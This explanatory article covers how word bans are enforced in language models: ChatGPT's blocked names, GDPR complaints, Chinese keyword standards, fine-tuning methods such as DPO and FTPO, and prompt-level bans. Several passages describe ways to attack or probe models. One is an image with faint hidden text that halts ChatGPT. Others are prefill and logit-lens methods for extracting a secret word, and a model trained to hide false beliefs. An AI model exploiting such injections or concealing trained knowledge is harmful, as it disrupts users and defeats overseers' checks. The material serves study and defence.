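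Hardly anyone else paid attention until 26 November 2024, when Reddit users began asking why ChatGPT couldn't say "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) reports that ChatGPT, when asked who David Mayer was, began to answer, stopped partway, erased everything it had written and showed an error message. Because ChatGPT streams its answers, the text was already on screen and had to be retracted visibly. Users soon found five more names with the same effect. The names did not have this effect in the API or, when Ars Technica tried it, in the Playground, OpenAI's test page for developers.

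OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later added that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. A spokesman told The New York Times (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024) that the company did not comment on individual cases. OpenAI therefore confirmed that it had a tool for blocking names, but it did not explain how the other five names had got onto the list.

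Reporters tried to fill the gap by looking for people who might have had a reason to complain:

| Name | Likely person | Known history |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed to filter the false statements |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor in Washington | Wrote that ChatGPT had invented a harassment scandal about him, but didn't sue |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data-protection expert | Had written about getting ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
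| Jonathan Zittrain | Law professor at Harvard | Says he never asked OpenAI to exclude him |
| David Faber | American television presenter | No known complaint |
| David Mayer | Unknown | Flagged by mistake, according to OpenAI |

Ars Technica concluded that the names probably came from complaints about false statements. That fits Hood and Turley well, but there is evidence against it as a general explanation. Mark Walters, an American radio host, had sued OpenAI for defamation, yet his name caused no error. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza's case suggests a request under European privacy law, which would be consistent with OpenAI's first statement. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls all these explanations speculation. The timing and the settlement make the link quite strong for Hood, but there is almost no evidence of one for Zittrain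 or Faber.

The name in the mistaken entry also belonged to David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the name as an alias, and Mayer's family told The New York Times that this had disrupted his travel plans, frozen his payments and blocked his academic correspondence. The watch list, like OpenAI's, contained a name that more than one person could share. OpenAI would not say whether its error was connected to him.

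ChatGPT could say "David Mayer" again by Tuesday 3 December, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. The other five names still caused the error that week. OpenAI doesn't discuss individual names, so the only way to find out whether one of them is blocked today is to try it in the app.

### What the name filter achieved

Hood wanted ChatGPT to stop calling him a criminal. The filter on his name seems to have stopped this in the consumer app within weeks, whereas retraining a model would have taken much longer. The filter was also cheap for the company and dependable.

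The filter protects Hood's reputation much less than it may seem to. It doesn't change the model, which can still produce the same story in any product that uses the API. Even in the app, an answer about "the Australian mayor who once worked at Note Printing Australia" contains no forbidden string, and anyone who knows Hood would recognise him. The filter also blocks true statements, so a user who asks ChatGPT about the rumour gets an error message instead of learning that Hood was the whistleblower. Turley objected to this in his email to The New York Times, calling it chilling for academics to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased by the program".

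Blocking a name also affects other people who have it, and people who deal with them. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who can't get help with a class list because one pupil is called David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that one user changed his own name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, and that the chatbot refused to acknowledge it.

Outsiders can also use a hard-coded name to interrupt a chatbot. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in a pale, barely legible font into a picture of a mathematical equation. When ChatGPT processed the picture, it stopped, and a user would not have known why. Ars Technica points out that website owners could add a forbidden name to their pages to keep ChatGPT from reading them. An operator can reduce this risk by filtering only what the model writes and by replacing the name instead of ending the conversation, although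 the model may still repeat a name planted in its input.

### Whether a block satisfies data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Two complaints by noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, raise the question of whether a filter meets that duty.

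The first complaint, from April 2024, is about a date of birth. It didn't name the person concerned, but Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. ChatGPT had given a wrong date, and Schrems asked OpenAI to stop this. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts.

Schrems's date of birth shows the limits of a string filter. Blocking the wrong date everywhere would damage answers about anything else that happened on that day. Blocking it only near his name would be more precise, but the model could then produce a different wrong date. Blocking his name would prevent all statements about him, including correct ones.

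The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Holmen complained to OpenAI himself and received a template answer. In the later complaint, which noyb (2025) filed with the Norwegian data-protection authority on 20 March 2025, he asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about him, and he suggests a fine.

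By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT no longer told the false story about Holmen. OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an older version, and that adding online search had since improved ChatGPT's accuracy. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb also attributes the change to search, but suspects that the data behind the story is still in the model. Search adds web pages about Holmen to the model's context but doesn't change its weights, so the model might still repeat the story when it answers without searching.

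The legal dispute is about what counts as correcting data inside a language model. In noyb's view, the GDPR covers data that a company processes internally as well as data it shows to others, so hiding a false statement isn't enough. Techdirt disagrees, arguing that deletion makes little sense for a system that isn't a database and holds no record on the person. The phrase "every reasonable step" could support either view. A filter might be the most that anyone could reasonably ask if developers had no practical way to remove one false association from a model, but if fine-tuning can remove it, a filter looks like the cheaper of two options.

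Neither complaint had been resolved when noyb last updated its case records. The Austrian authority decided that the first complaint wasn't its alone to handle, and in January 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit. It was still pending 19 months after filing, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The second complaint also went to Ireland, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Dublin office doesn't really control the model and that Norway should decide. noyb still listed that complaint as pending 20 months after filing.

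### Keyword libraries in China

Chinese regulators expect companies both to use word lists and to train their models. Two official documents give the details. TC260, the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards, wrote the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

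Both documents describe a "keyword library" and set nearly the same figures for it:

| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the library | At least 10,000 keywords | The same |
| Threats to the state and public order, eight kinds | At least 200 keywords for each | The same |
| Discrimination, nine kinds | At least 100 keywords for each | The same |
| Updates | At least weekly | The same |
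| Status of these figures | Recommendations | In an appendix "for reference" |
| Users who keep entering forbidden content | Measures such as suspension after three times in a row or five in a day | The company sets a limit and announces it |

The eight kinds in the second row include subversion, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. The minimums for all seventeen kinds add up to 2,500 keywords, so companies can distribute the other 7,500 as they like. The documents define the kinds of content, and each company chooses the words.

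China's TC260-003 recommends a list of 10,000 banned words but does not require one that long. The size is something a company "should" meet rather than "shall" meet, and missing a "should" doesn't affect the overall result of its safety assessment. In practice, such figures may matter more, because companies submit their assessments when they register a service with the authorities. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of the 2025 standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

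Companies also use the keywords to clean training data, to detect forbidden content in what users type and to check samples of the model's output during safety assessments. The 2025 standard adds that when a model runs on a user's own device, a security module must review the generated text with a keyword library or similar technology. The library must receive regular updates whenever the device is online.

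A company could not pass the assessment with a filter alone, because both documents define the tested text as the model's original output before any other processing. The model itself has to avoid risky content, which usually means training. Testers ask it at least 1,000 questions from a collection designed to bring out 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of them. Since up to 100 bad answers in 1,000 are acceptable at this stage, a company that wants to keep them from the public still has a use for a filter.

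The assessment also penalises blocking too much. Testers ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. It has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model can't pass by refusing whenever politics comes up. Few word-level rules elsewhere set a fixed limit on false alarms. However, the limit applies only to refusals, and a model can answer a question about Chinese history but leave out whatever the authorities dislike.

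### DeepSeek's app and its weights

DeepSeek, which helped draft the 2025 standard, offers a chatbot on its own servers and also publishes the weights of its models. Comparing the chatbot with a downloaded copy of the same model can separate the effect of a filter from the effect of training. The copy keeps everything the model learned in training, but it runs without any filter or system prompt that DeepSeek adds on its servers.

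To find out where a restriction comes from, a researcher can put the same question to the app and to the downloaded model. If the app refuses and the downloaded model answers, the cause is the filter or the system prompt. If both refuse, or both give the same official-sounding answer, the cause is more likely to be training. The comparison needs the same model version on both sides and several attempts at each question, because sampling can produce a refusal once and an answer the next time. If a half-written answer vanishes from the screen, as it did with "David Mayer", a separate program has removed it, since a model can't delete text it has already sent.

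To pass the Chinese tests, a model must refuse 95% of the questions it should refuse, with no filter in place. If DeepSeek trains its models to pass, the downloaded versions should keep most restrictions on whole subjects, because those restrictions are in the weights. They should lose the keyword filter, which catches answers that the training fails to prevent and is updated weekly to cover new events. A downloaded model can't receive those updates, and its user has no need to install a filter. A ban on a name that became sensitive after training would therefore exist only in the app.

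## Training a model to avoid words

Training stores a word ban in the model's weights, so the ban applies wherever the model runs, even without a filter, and the model writes at its normal speed. But developers can't lift the ban on a word by deleting an entry, as they could with a blocklist, and training aimed at one word can change how the model uses others.

### Leaving the word out of the examples

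The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on examples that don't contain the word. This needs no special penalty, because ordinary training already lowers the logit of every token except the correct one. Filtering the pretraining data is a much larger operation with different aims.

At each position in an example, training pushes the correct next token's logit up in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose the example reads "Simmer the beans in a large saucepan". *Saucepan*, with a probability of 0.24, gets an upward push of 0.76, while *pot* gets a downward push of 0.67 and *bowl* one of 0.09. If *pot* is never the correct token, it gets only downward pushes, but these weaken as its probability falls, reaching 0.01 at a probability of 0.01.

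Training can quickly reduce a model's use of particular words. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a mixture of English and French, then on English alone. Although nothing penalised French, the model's output of it dropped sharply in fewer than 100 training steps (updates of the weights).

Deleting examples that contain a word also removes the contexts where the word is likely. If a developer removes every text about tapestries from the fine-tuning data, training changes how the model writes about tapestries only indirectly. Replacing the word would keep the context and teach the model an alternative, but someone has to choose a good replacement for each sentence.

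### Penalising the word

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired ones. The ordinary loss at each position is $-\log p(x)$, where $x$ is the correct token. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced, adds a penalty for tokens the model should avoid:

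$$L = -\log p(x) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the set of tokens to avoid, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $C$ includes *pot*, a probability of 0.67 for *pot* adds about 1.1 to the loss. A probability of 0.1 adds 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01.

Welleck and colleagues developed the method to reduce repetition. When their ordinary model always chose the most likely token, 43% of the short token sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They therefore filled $C$ with tokens that had already appeared in the text. A developer could instead fill it with tokens from a blocklist. Li and colleagues (2020) used a similar penalty against unwanted tokens and phrases in dialogue models.

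The penalty can also affect words that aren't in $C$. When $\alpha$ is 1 and a forbidden token has a probability above 0.5, a training step raises the logits of all other tokens, whether or not they fit. If *pot* is forbidden and *saucepan* is correct, *bowl* gets an upward push of 0.09, whereas ordinary training would push it down by the same amount. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) gives this as one reason the method works poorly on single tokens. The other reason is that tokens in $C$ interfere with each other. For example, if one forbidden token has a probability of 0.8, the formula pushes the less probable forbidden tokens up.

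Another weakness is that the model learns only from the training texts, which may seldom contain the contexts in which it would produce the forbidden phrase. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a version in which the model writes a continuation and the loss penalises repeated phrases in it. Fewer than 1,500 updates reduced repetition substantially. Human judges also preferred text from models trained with unlikelihood to text from an ordinary model with repeated phrases blocked during beam search.

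### Training on pairs with DPO

To enforce a word-level rule through preference training, a developer needs pairs in which the rejected output contains the forbidden word and the preferred one doesn't. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

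where $y_w$ is the preferred output, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the original model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets measures how far training has shifted the balance towards the preferred output.

Two whole stories differ in hundreds of places, and DPO doesn't indicate which difference matters. If the preferred story is also shorter, the model may learn to write shorter stories. Developers can avoid this by making each output a single token that follows the same text. The expression in brackets then becomes the change in the gap between the two tokens' logits.

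Even then, DPO keeps widening the gap after the preferred token is well ahead. The strength of each push depends on $\beta$, which the developer chooses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the push still has 54% of its initial strength once the gap has grown by 10 logits, which multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred token by about 22,000. With $\beta$ at 1, the push has practically stopped by then, but the model may stop learning too early. The loss doesn't include the logits of other tokens, so it doesn't prevent them from shifting when the shared weights change.

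### FTPO, step by step

Paech and colleagues designed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) to remove overused expressions without these side effects. It gets its training data from the Antislop sampler, which records each position where the model began a forbidden expression, along with the alternatives that passed the min-p filter.

In one training item, a user has asked for a story and the model has written "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is *Elara*, and the accepted ones are *Madelyne*, *Nadia*, *Freya* and *Isolde*. Training acts only on the choice of this token, but it promotes all four alternatives. If it promoted only *Nadia*, the model might start calling every princess Nadia.

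The loss has three terms. The preference term raises the accepted names above *Elara*:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c \log\left(1 + e^{m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

For each accepted name $c$, $\Delta_c$ is its logit minus that of *Elara*, and $m$ is the lead it should reach, by default 2. The weight $w_c$ is $(m - \Delta_c)/m$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. With the default margin, the values are:

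| Lead of an accepted name over *Elara* | Penalty before weighting | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 or more | 0.7 or less | 0 |

Once *Nadia* leads by 2, it drops out of the average, and training concentrates on the names that haven't reached that margin. When all four have reached it, the preference term stops contributing, and each name is at least 7.4 times as likely as *Elara*. If every lead is exactly 2, *Elara* still has a 3% chance among the five names, so stopping at the margin limits how completely this training can remove a word.

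The other two terms keep the logits close to their original values. If $d_j$ is the change in the logit of token $j$, they are

$$L_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\bigl(|d_j| - \tau, 0\bigr)^2 \qquad L_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} d_j^2$$

$T$ contains *Elara* and the four accepted names. Their logits can move by up to $\tau$ without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the square of the excess. $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary, where any change to a logit incurs a penalty. The total loss is the preference term plus these two penalties, each multiplied by a weight that the developer sets.

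Both terms measure changes in logits because a word's probability can change even when its logit doesn't. In the beans example, banning *pot* raised the probability of *bowl* from 0.09 to 0.27, although its logit stayed at 0. A penalty on changes in probability would push down the logit of *bowl*, which has nothing to do with the ban.

Paech and colleagues tested these safeguards by changing one setting at a time on Gemma 3 12B. They planned to stop each run once the model favoured the accepted tokens in 95% of training pairs. GPT-5 again graded the writing.

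| Setting | Writing quality | Suppression rate | Average change in the rejected token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 67.8 | 0% | none |
| FTPO with default settings | 67.9 | 84.5% | −3.9 |
| Margin raised from 2 to 16 | 19.6 | 98.2% | −7.0 |
| No penalty on changes in $T$ | 39.7 | 94.5% | −8.3 |
| Strong penalty on changes in $T$ | 69.7 | 55.9% | −1.5 |

A margin of 16 effectively disables the switch-off. The model trained with it used 98% fewer forbidden expressions, but only because it ended up repeating single words. With the strong penalty, the writing stayed good, but the model reached only 74% on the training pairs and kept almost half of its overused expressions.

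### How FTPO compares with DPO

In the main comparison, Paech and colleagues used both methods to train Gemma 3 12B on identical single-token pairs, with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. They changed only the last five layers and the output layer, and planned to stop at 85% of pairs. They ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. Besides the short texts, Claude Sonnet 4 graded stories of about 30,000 tokens. They also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

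| Version | Suppression rate | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 0.590 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 0.559 |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 0.565 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 0.592 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 0.541 |
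| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 0.549 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 0.571 |

FTPO suppressed the unwanted words more than DPO did and kept the writing score within about one point of the unmodified model's. DPO lowered that score by between 5 and 13 points, with the largest drop in long stories. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the unmodified model scored 0.888, the FTPO versions between 0.876 and 0.889, and the DPO versions between 0.847 and 0.864.

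FTPO still had side effects. With 2,000 patterns, MMLU fell from 0.590 to 0.559, and the grade for long stories fell by almost four points. Oddly, MMLU fell least with the longest list under both methods. Paech and colleagues don't explain this, and the table has only one run for each combination, so it is hard to say how much knowledge a developer should expect a model to lose.

The choice of $\beta$ also explains part of DPO's poor results. On a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO with $\beta$ at 1 suppressed 74.7% of the forbidden expressions and lost less than 1% in quality, while FTPO suppressed 94.4% with a similarly small loss. Someone who already uses DPO could therefore get a usable result by raising $\beta$, but about 4.5 times as many forbidden expressions would remain as with FTPO.

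Results on other models varied. With 1,000 patterns, FTPO reached 89.5% suppression on Mistral Small 3.2 and raised its writing grade from 72.9 to 74.6. Llama 3.3 70B tended to break down into repetition during preference training, so the researchers trained only its output layer. Suppression reached 66.4%, and writing quality fell by about one point.

All these tests concern expressions that models overuse in fiction. These usually have many acceptable substitutes, which FTPO needs for its list of accepted tokens. A slur or a person's name may have no substitute that keeps the sentence's meaning. The researchers leave toxic text to future work.

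### How training creates word habits

Many overused words may come from preference training. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) studied words such as "delve" and "intricate" using Meta's Llama model. They imitated the training procedure with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain words. Someone who compares two texts at a time may like "intricate" in both but can't see that it also appears in hundreds of others. Juzek and Ward add that the people who rate texts for training may expect different words than the model's users do.

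The goblin habit in OpenAI's models shows how a reward can have this effect unintentionally. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The complaints led to a check of its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words. They found that "goblin" had become more common and that "gremlin" had risen by 52%. OpenAI wasn't alarmed and returned to the question only after GPT-5.4, when mentions of creatures became even more common.

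This time, staff noticed that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in conversations with the Nerdy personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, on average about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The personality's system prompt asked for "playful use of language", which explained some of the whimsy but not why it got worse with each model.

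The staff then compared the model's training outputs for the same tasks, with and without the creature words, and found that the Nerdy reward favoured outputs that mentioned goblins. This was unintentional, as the reward was for playfulness and creature metaphors apparently scored well as a sign of it.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but when OpenAI tracked the words during training, their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so a change to one can carry over to the other. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can make this worse, in which outputs with the rewarded tic become examples for later fine-tuning and the next model learns the tic from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins.

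OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The repairs to the reward and the training data came too late for GPT-5.5, which used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, despite never having a Nerdy setting. Codex's base instructions, which are more than 3,500 words long, include the stopgap instruction twice, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's New AI Models Ordered To Never Talk About 'Goblins'*.

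Futurism's *OpenAI Strangely Concerned About Goblins* recounts that users found this instruction before OpenAI had explained it. The company published its account on 29 April 2026, after the press took an interest. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about 'goblins'* reports that LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous models, also saw more creature words from GPT-5.5, although it gave the model no instruction against them. This is independent evidence that the habit was in the model itself. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction from Codex for users who like the goblin references.

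OpenAI's explanation of the cause relies on its own data, which outsiders can't check. The company also gives no figures for a model trained from the start with the corrected reward and data. Retiring the personality clearly reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4, but that doesn't show how well the corrections to training work.

### What remains in the model

A model that has stopped using a word may still have everything it learned about it. In an extreme case, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a version of Taboo in which the only forbidden word is the secret one. They trained 20 models, each with a different common noun as its secret word.

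During fine-tuning, each model had to infer a secret word from hints, because the word appeared nowhere in the prompts or the training conversations. A stronger model wrote these conversations, in which the user asked for hints or guessed wrong and never found the word. Leaving a word out of the examples can therefore train a model to talk about a concept without using the word for it.

The researchers then tried to recover the secret in several ways, with ten attempts for each model:

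| Method | Share of models whose word came out at least once |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Starting the answer with words such as "My secret word is" | 15% |
| The same after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, five best candidates | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five best candidates | 55% |

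The last two methods examine the model's internal state. A model processes text in a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into logits. The logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer, here layer 32, to show which tokens the model would predict from there. In the model whose secret was "smile", that word became highly probable in the middle-to-late layers while the model was writing a hint, then disappeared before the output. A sparse autoencoder splits the internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and one of these features was for "smile".

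The training reliably kept the model from using the word when it was asked direct questions, but worked much less well when a game was under way and someone other than the model had written the start of its answer. Developers whose interface lets users begin the model's reply should test for this.

These models had to keep the word to give good hints, but a model that avoids *Elara* in its stories doesn't, so the experiment can't show that every trained ban leaves as much trace of the word in the model. Cywiński and colleagues caution that a one-token secret is a simple case, and that having another model guess the secret would probably not work for more complex ones, such as a hidden objective.

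Another technique compares a model before and after fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both versions on the same ordinary web text, records which tokens' logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears among the largest increases. For the model trained to hide "smile", "selfies" was among the most boosted tokens at 51.8% of positions, "emojis" at 42.7% and "photos" at 32.7%. "Smile" itself wasn't among the top twenty, but anyone reading the list could guess the subject.

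That list is a single example, and many of its other entries were a dash joined to a common word. Kocher and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs and then to conceal them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. It requires the logits of both versions of a model, so an outsider can use it on open-weight models but not on most commercial chatbots.

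Luo and colleagues examined how long a model retains its knowledge of words it has stopped using. In their main experiment, they trained a model on an artificial language in which each symbol had several synonyms, then fine-tuned it on text from which they had removed half of the synonyms. The model soon almost never produced the removed synonyms. But when one appeared in the context, the model still treated it as equivalent to the others and predicted what followed correctly. It lost this ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

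Luo and colleagues attribute the two changes to different causes. Fine-tuning pushes the model's output steadily away from the missing expressions, so the change grows in proportion to the number of steps. Random noise in the updates erodes the internal representations, but the noise partly cancels out, so this change grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If this is right, halving the learning rate, the size of each update, should make suppression take twice as long and the loss of representations four times as long. Measurements at three learning rates fitted this pattern.

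In one variation, which resembles the switch-off in FTPO, the researchers changed the loss so that a token stopped contributing once its logit was far enough below the highest one. The model then still produced the missing expressions at a low rate, and their representations eroded as fast as before. So pushing a word's probability further down did not make the model lose its knowledge of the word any faster.

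The bilingual model behaved similarly. It recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data while its representations of the language were intact, but relearning was much harder after they had eroded. The result was similar for English and Turkish. In two small programming models, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B, the researchers found the same separation only in some cases. They tested supervised fine-tuning, not preference training, and a whole language is a much larger target than a word.

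FTPO probably leaves even more of the model's computation unchanged. On Gemma, it changes only the last five layers, so the earlier layers still compute the same things about *Elara* in a given text. On Llama, it changes only the output layer. This does no harm to a reader who is tired of the name, and the model can still discuss a book with a character called Elara.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, has asked for fine-tuning so that the model gives accurate results about him. A short fine-tuning run might stop the model from repeating the story but leave the association behind it in the weights. That would be a problem for anyone who wants the information gone, and noyb's objection to filters would apply to fine-tuning as well. Training for much longer might eventually erode the association, but the training noise that erodes it isn't specific to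 Holmen and would presumably erode other knowledge that the fine-tuning examples don't use.

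## Telling the model not to use a word

The easiest way to enforce a word-level rule is to write it into the prompt, such as "Do not use the word *pot*". Anyone who can prompt the model can do this, without access to its weights or logits. OpenAI used this kind of instruction to tell Codex not to mention goblins.

### How an instruction works

Telling a model not to use the word *pot* makes the word less likely only if training has taught the model to follow prohibitions, since the instruction itself doesn't change the model's weights or block any tokens. Pretraining alone doesn't teach this reliably, because in ordinary text a sentence that mentions pots often comes before more sentences about pots.

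An instruction can cover a whole category of words and allow exceptions, as the Codex ban does, and it can also suggest what to write instead. However, the model has to process the whole instruction in every conversation. A list of 2,000 phrases, at about four tokens each, would add about 8,000 tokens to each prompt. Such a list also includes the forbidden words in the prompt, and some people worry that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it.

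### The pink elephant problem

People who are told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) called a similar failure in language models the "Pink Elephant Problem". They told chatbots to avoid one topic and talk about a related one instead. In their example, a chatbot that helps people apply to British universities must not bring up American ones.

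The test conversations led towards the forbidden topic, and in some the user asked about it directly. GPT-4 judged whether the chatbot's last reply mentioned the topic, even indirectly. On a sample of 200 replies, it agreed with one human annotator 98.5% of the time and with another 94.5%.

| Model | Mentions without the ban | Mentions with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
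| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes 7B after extra training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B after extra training | 34% | 15% |

The ban didn't make either OpenHermes model mention the topic less often, and the smaller one mentioned it slightly more. Sometimes the models answered the question and then apologised, saying they weren't allowed to talk about the topic.

For the extra training, the researchers generated 162,000 conversations in which the chatbot eventually mentioned a forbidden topic. They had a model criticise the last reply and rewrite it without the topic, then used the original and the rewrite as the rejected and preferred outputs for DPO. None of the topic pairs in the test had appeared in training, so the models had learned to obey new bans, not just to avoid certain subjects. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

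These models are old, so their exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. The results still matter because they show that obeying a ban is a separate ability, which a model can lack even if it follows other instructions well.

### How likely the word was anyway

A model is more likely to use a forbidden word when that word is the obvious choice. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The test used 2,500 prompts, each with one natural answer, such as "Spill the ___" (*beans*), and the model had to reply with exactly one word.

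Rana first measured $P_0$, the probability that the model would give the expected word without any ban, and called it "semantic pressure". It is the sum of the probabilities of the word's forms with different capitals and spaces. Rana then added an instruction not to use the word and drew 16 answers per prompt.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
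| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

The curve that best fits all 40,000 answers is

$$p(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. It gives a violation rate of 5% for a word the model would never have used, 17% at a probability of 0.5 and 45% for a word it was certain to use. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve.

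The instruction helped overall. Without it, the expected word had an average probability of about 49%, and with it, about 23% of answers contained the word. But naming the word sometimes raised its probability. This happened in 27% of the 624 prompts where the model's most likely answer under the ban was the forbidden word, and in 13% of the other prompts. In most failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability too little or barely changed it.

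Backfiring matters most for words the model seldom uses. In the lowest group of the table, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.02 in the 942 prompts where it worked and raised it by an average of 0.41 in the 62 where it failed. These changes roughly cancel out. A company that wants to ban a slur its chatbot hardly ever produces should therefore test whether naming the slur in the prompt makes it less likely to appear.

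Using the logit lens, Rana also found no difference between cases where the model obeyed and cases where it failed until the last six of its 28 layers. For words with a probability of at least 0.8, the first token's probability was about 0.93 in both groups without the ban. With the ban, it ended at 0.22 when the model obeyed and 0.86 when it didn't. Rana then copied the internal state from a run without the ban into a late layer of a run with it. This raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 where the ban had worked and lowered it by up to 0.15 where it had failed. The late layers therefore carry the effect of the instruction, both when it makes the word less likely and when it makes it more likely.

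The test is harder than most real uses. A model asked to name the capital of France in one word without using *Paris* has no correct answer left, whereas a model writing a paragraph can rephrase. The study covers only one model. Its first version contained several measurement errors, and the figures here come from a revised version for which Rana reran every experiment. Rana suggests banning a category instead of a word, as in "Do not mention any cities", but has not tested whether this works better.

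### The white bear study

A model that obeys might still be influenced by the word it has to avoid. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for this influence, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. The title refers to a 1987 psychology experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear found the thought hard to suppress.

The researchers used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm, and 136 writing tasks, such as describing an arctic environment. Each task came in five versions: no addition, a request to include the concept, a ban on naming it, a ban that described the concept without naming it, and a ban on something unrelated.

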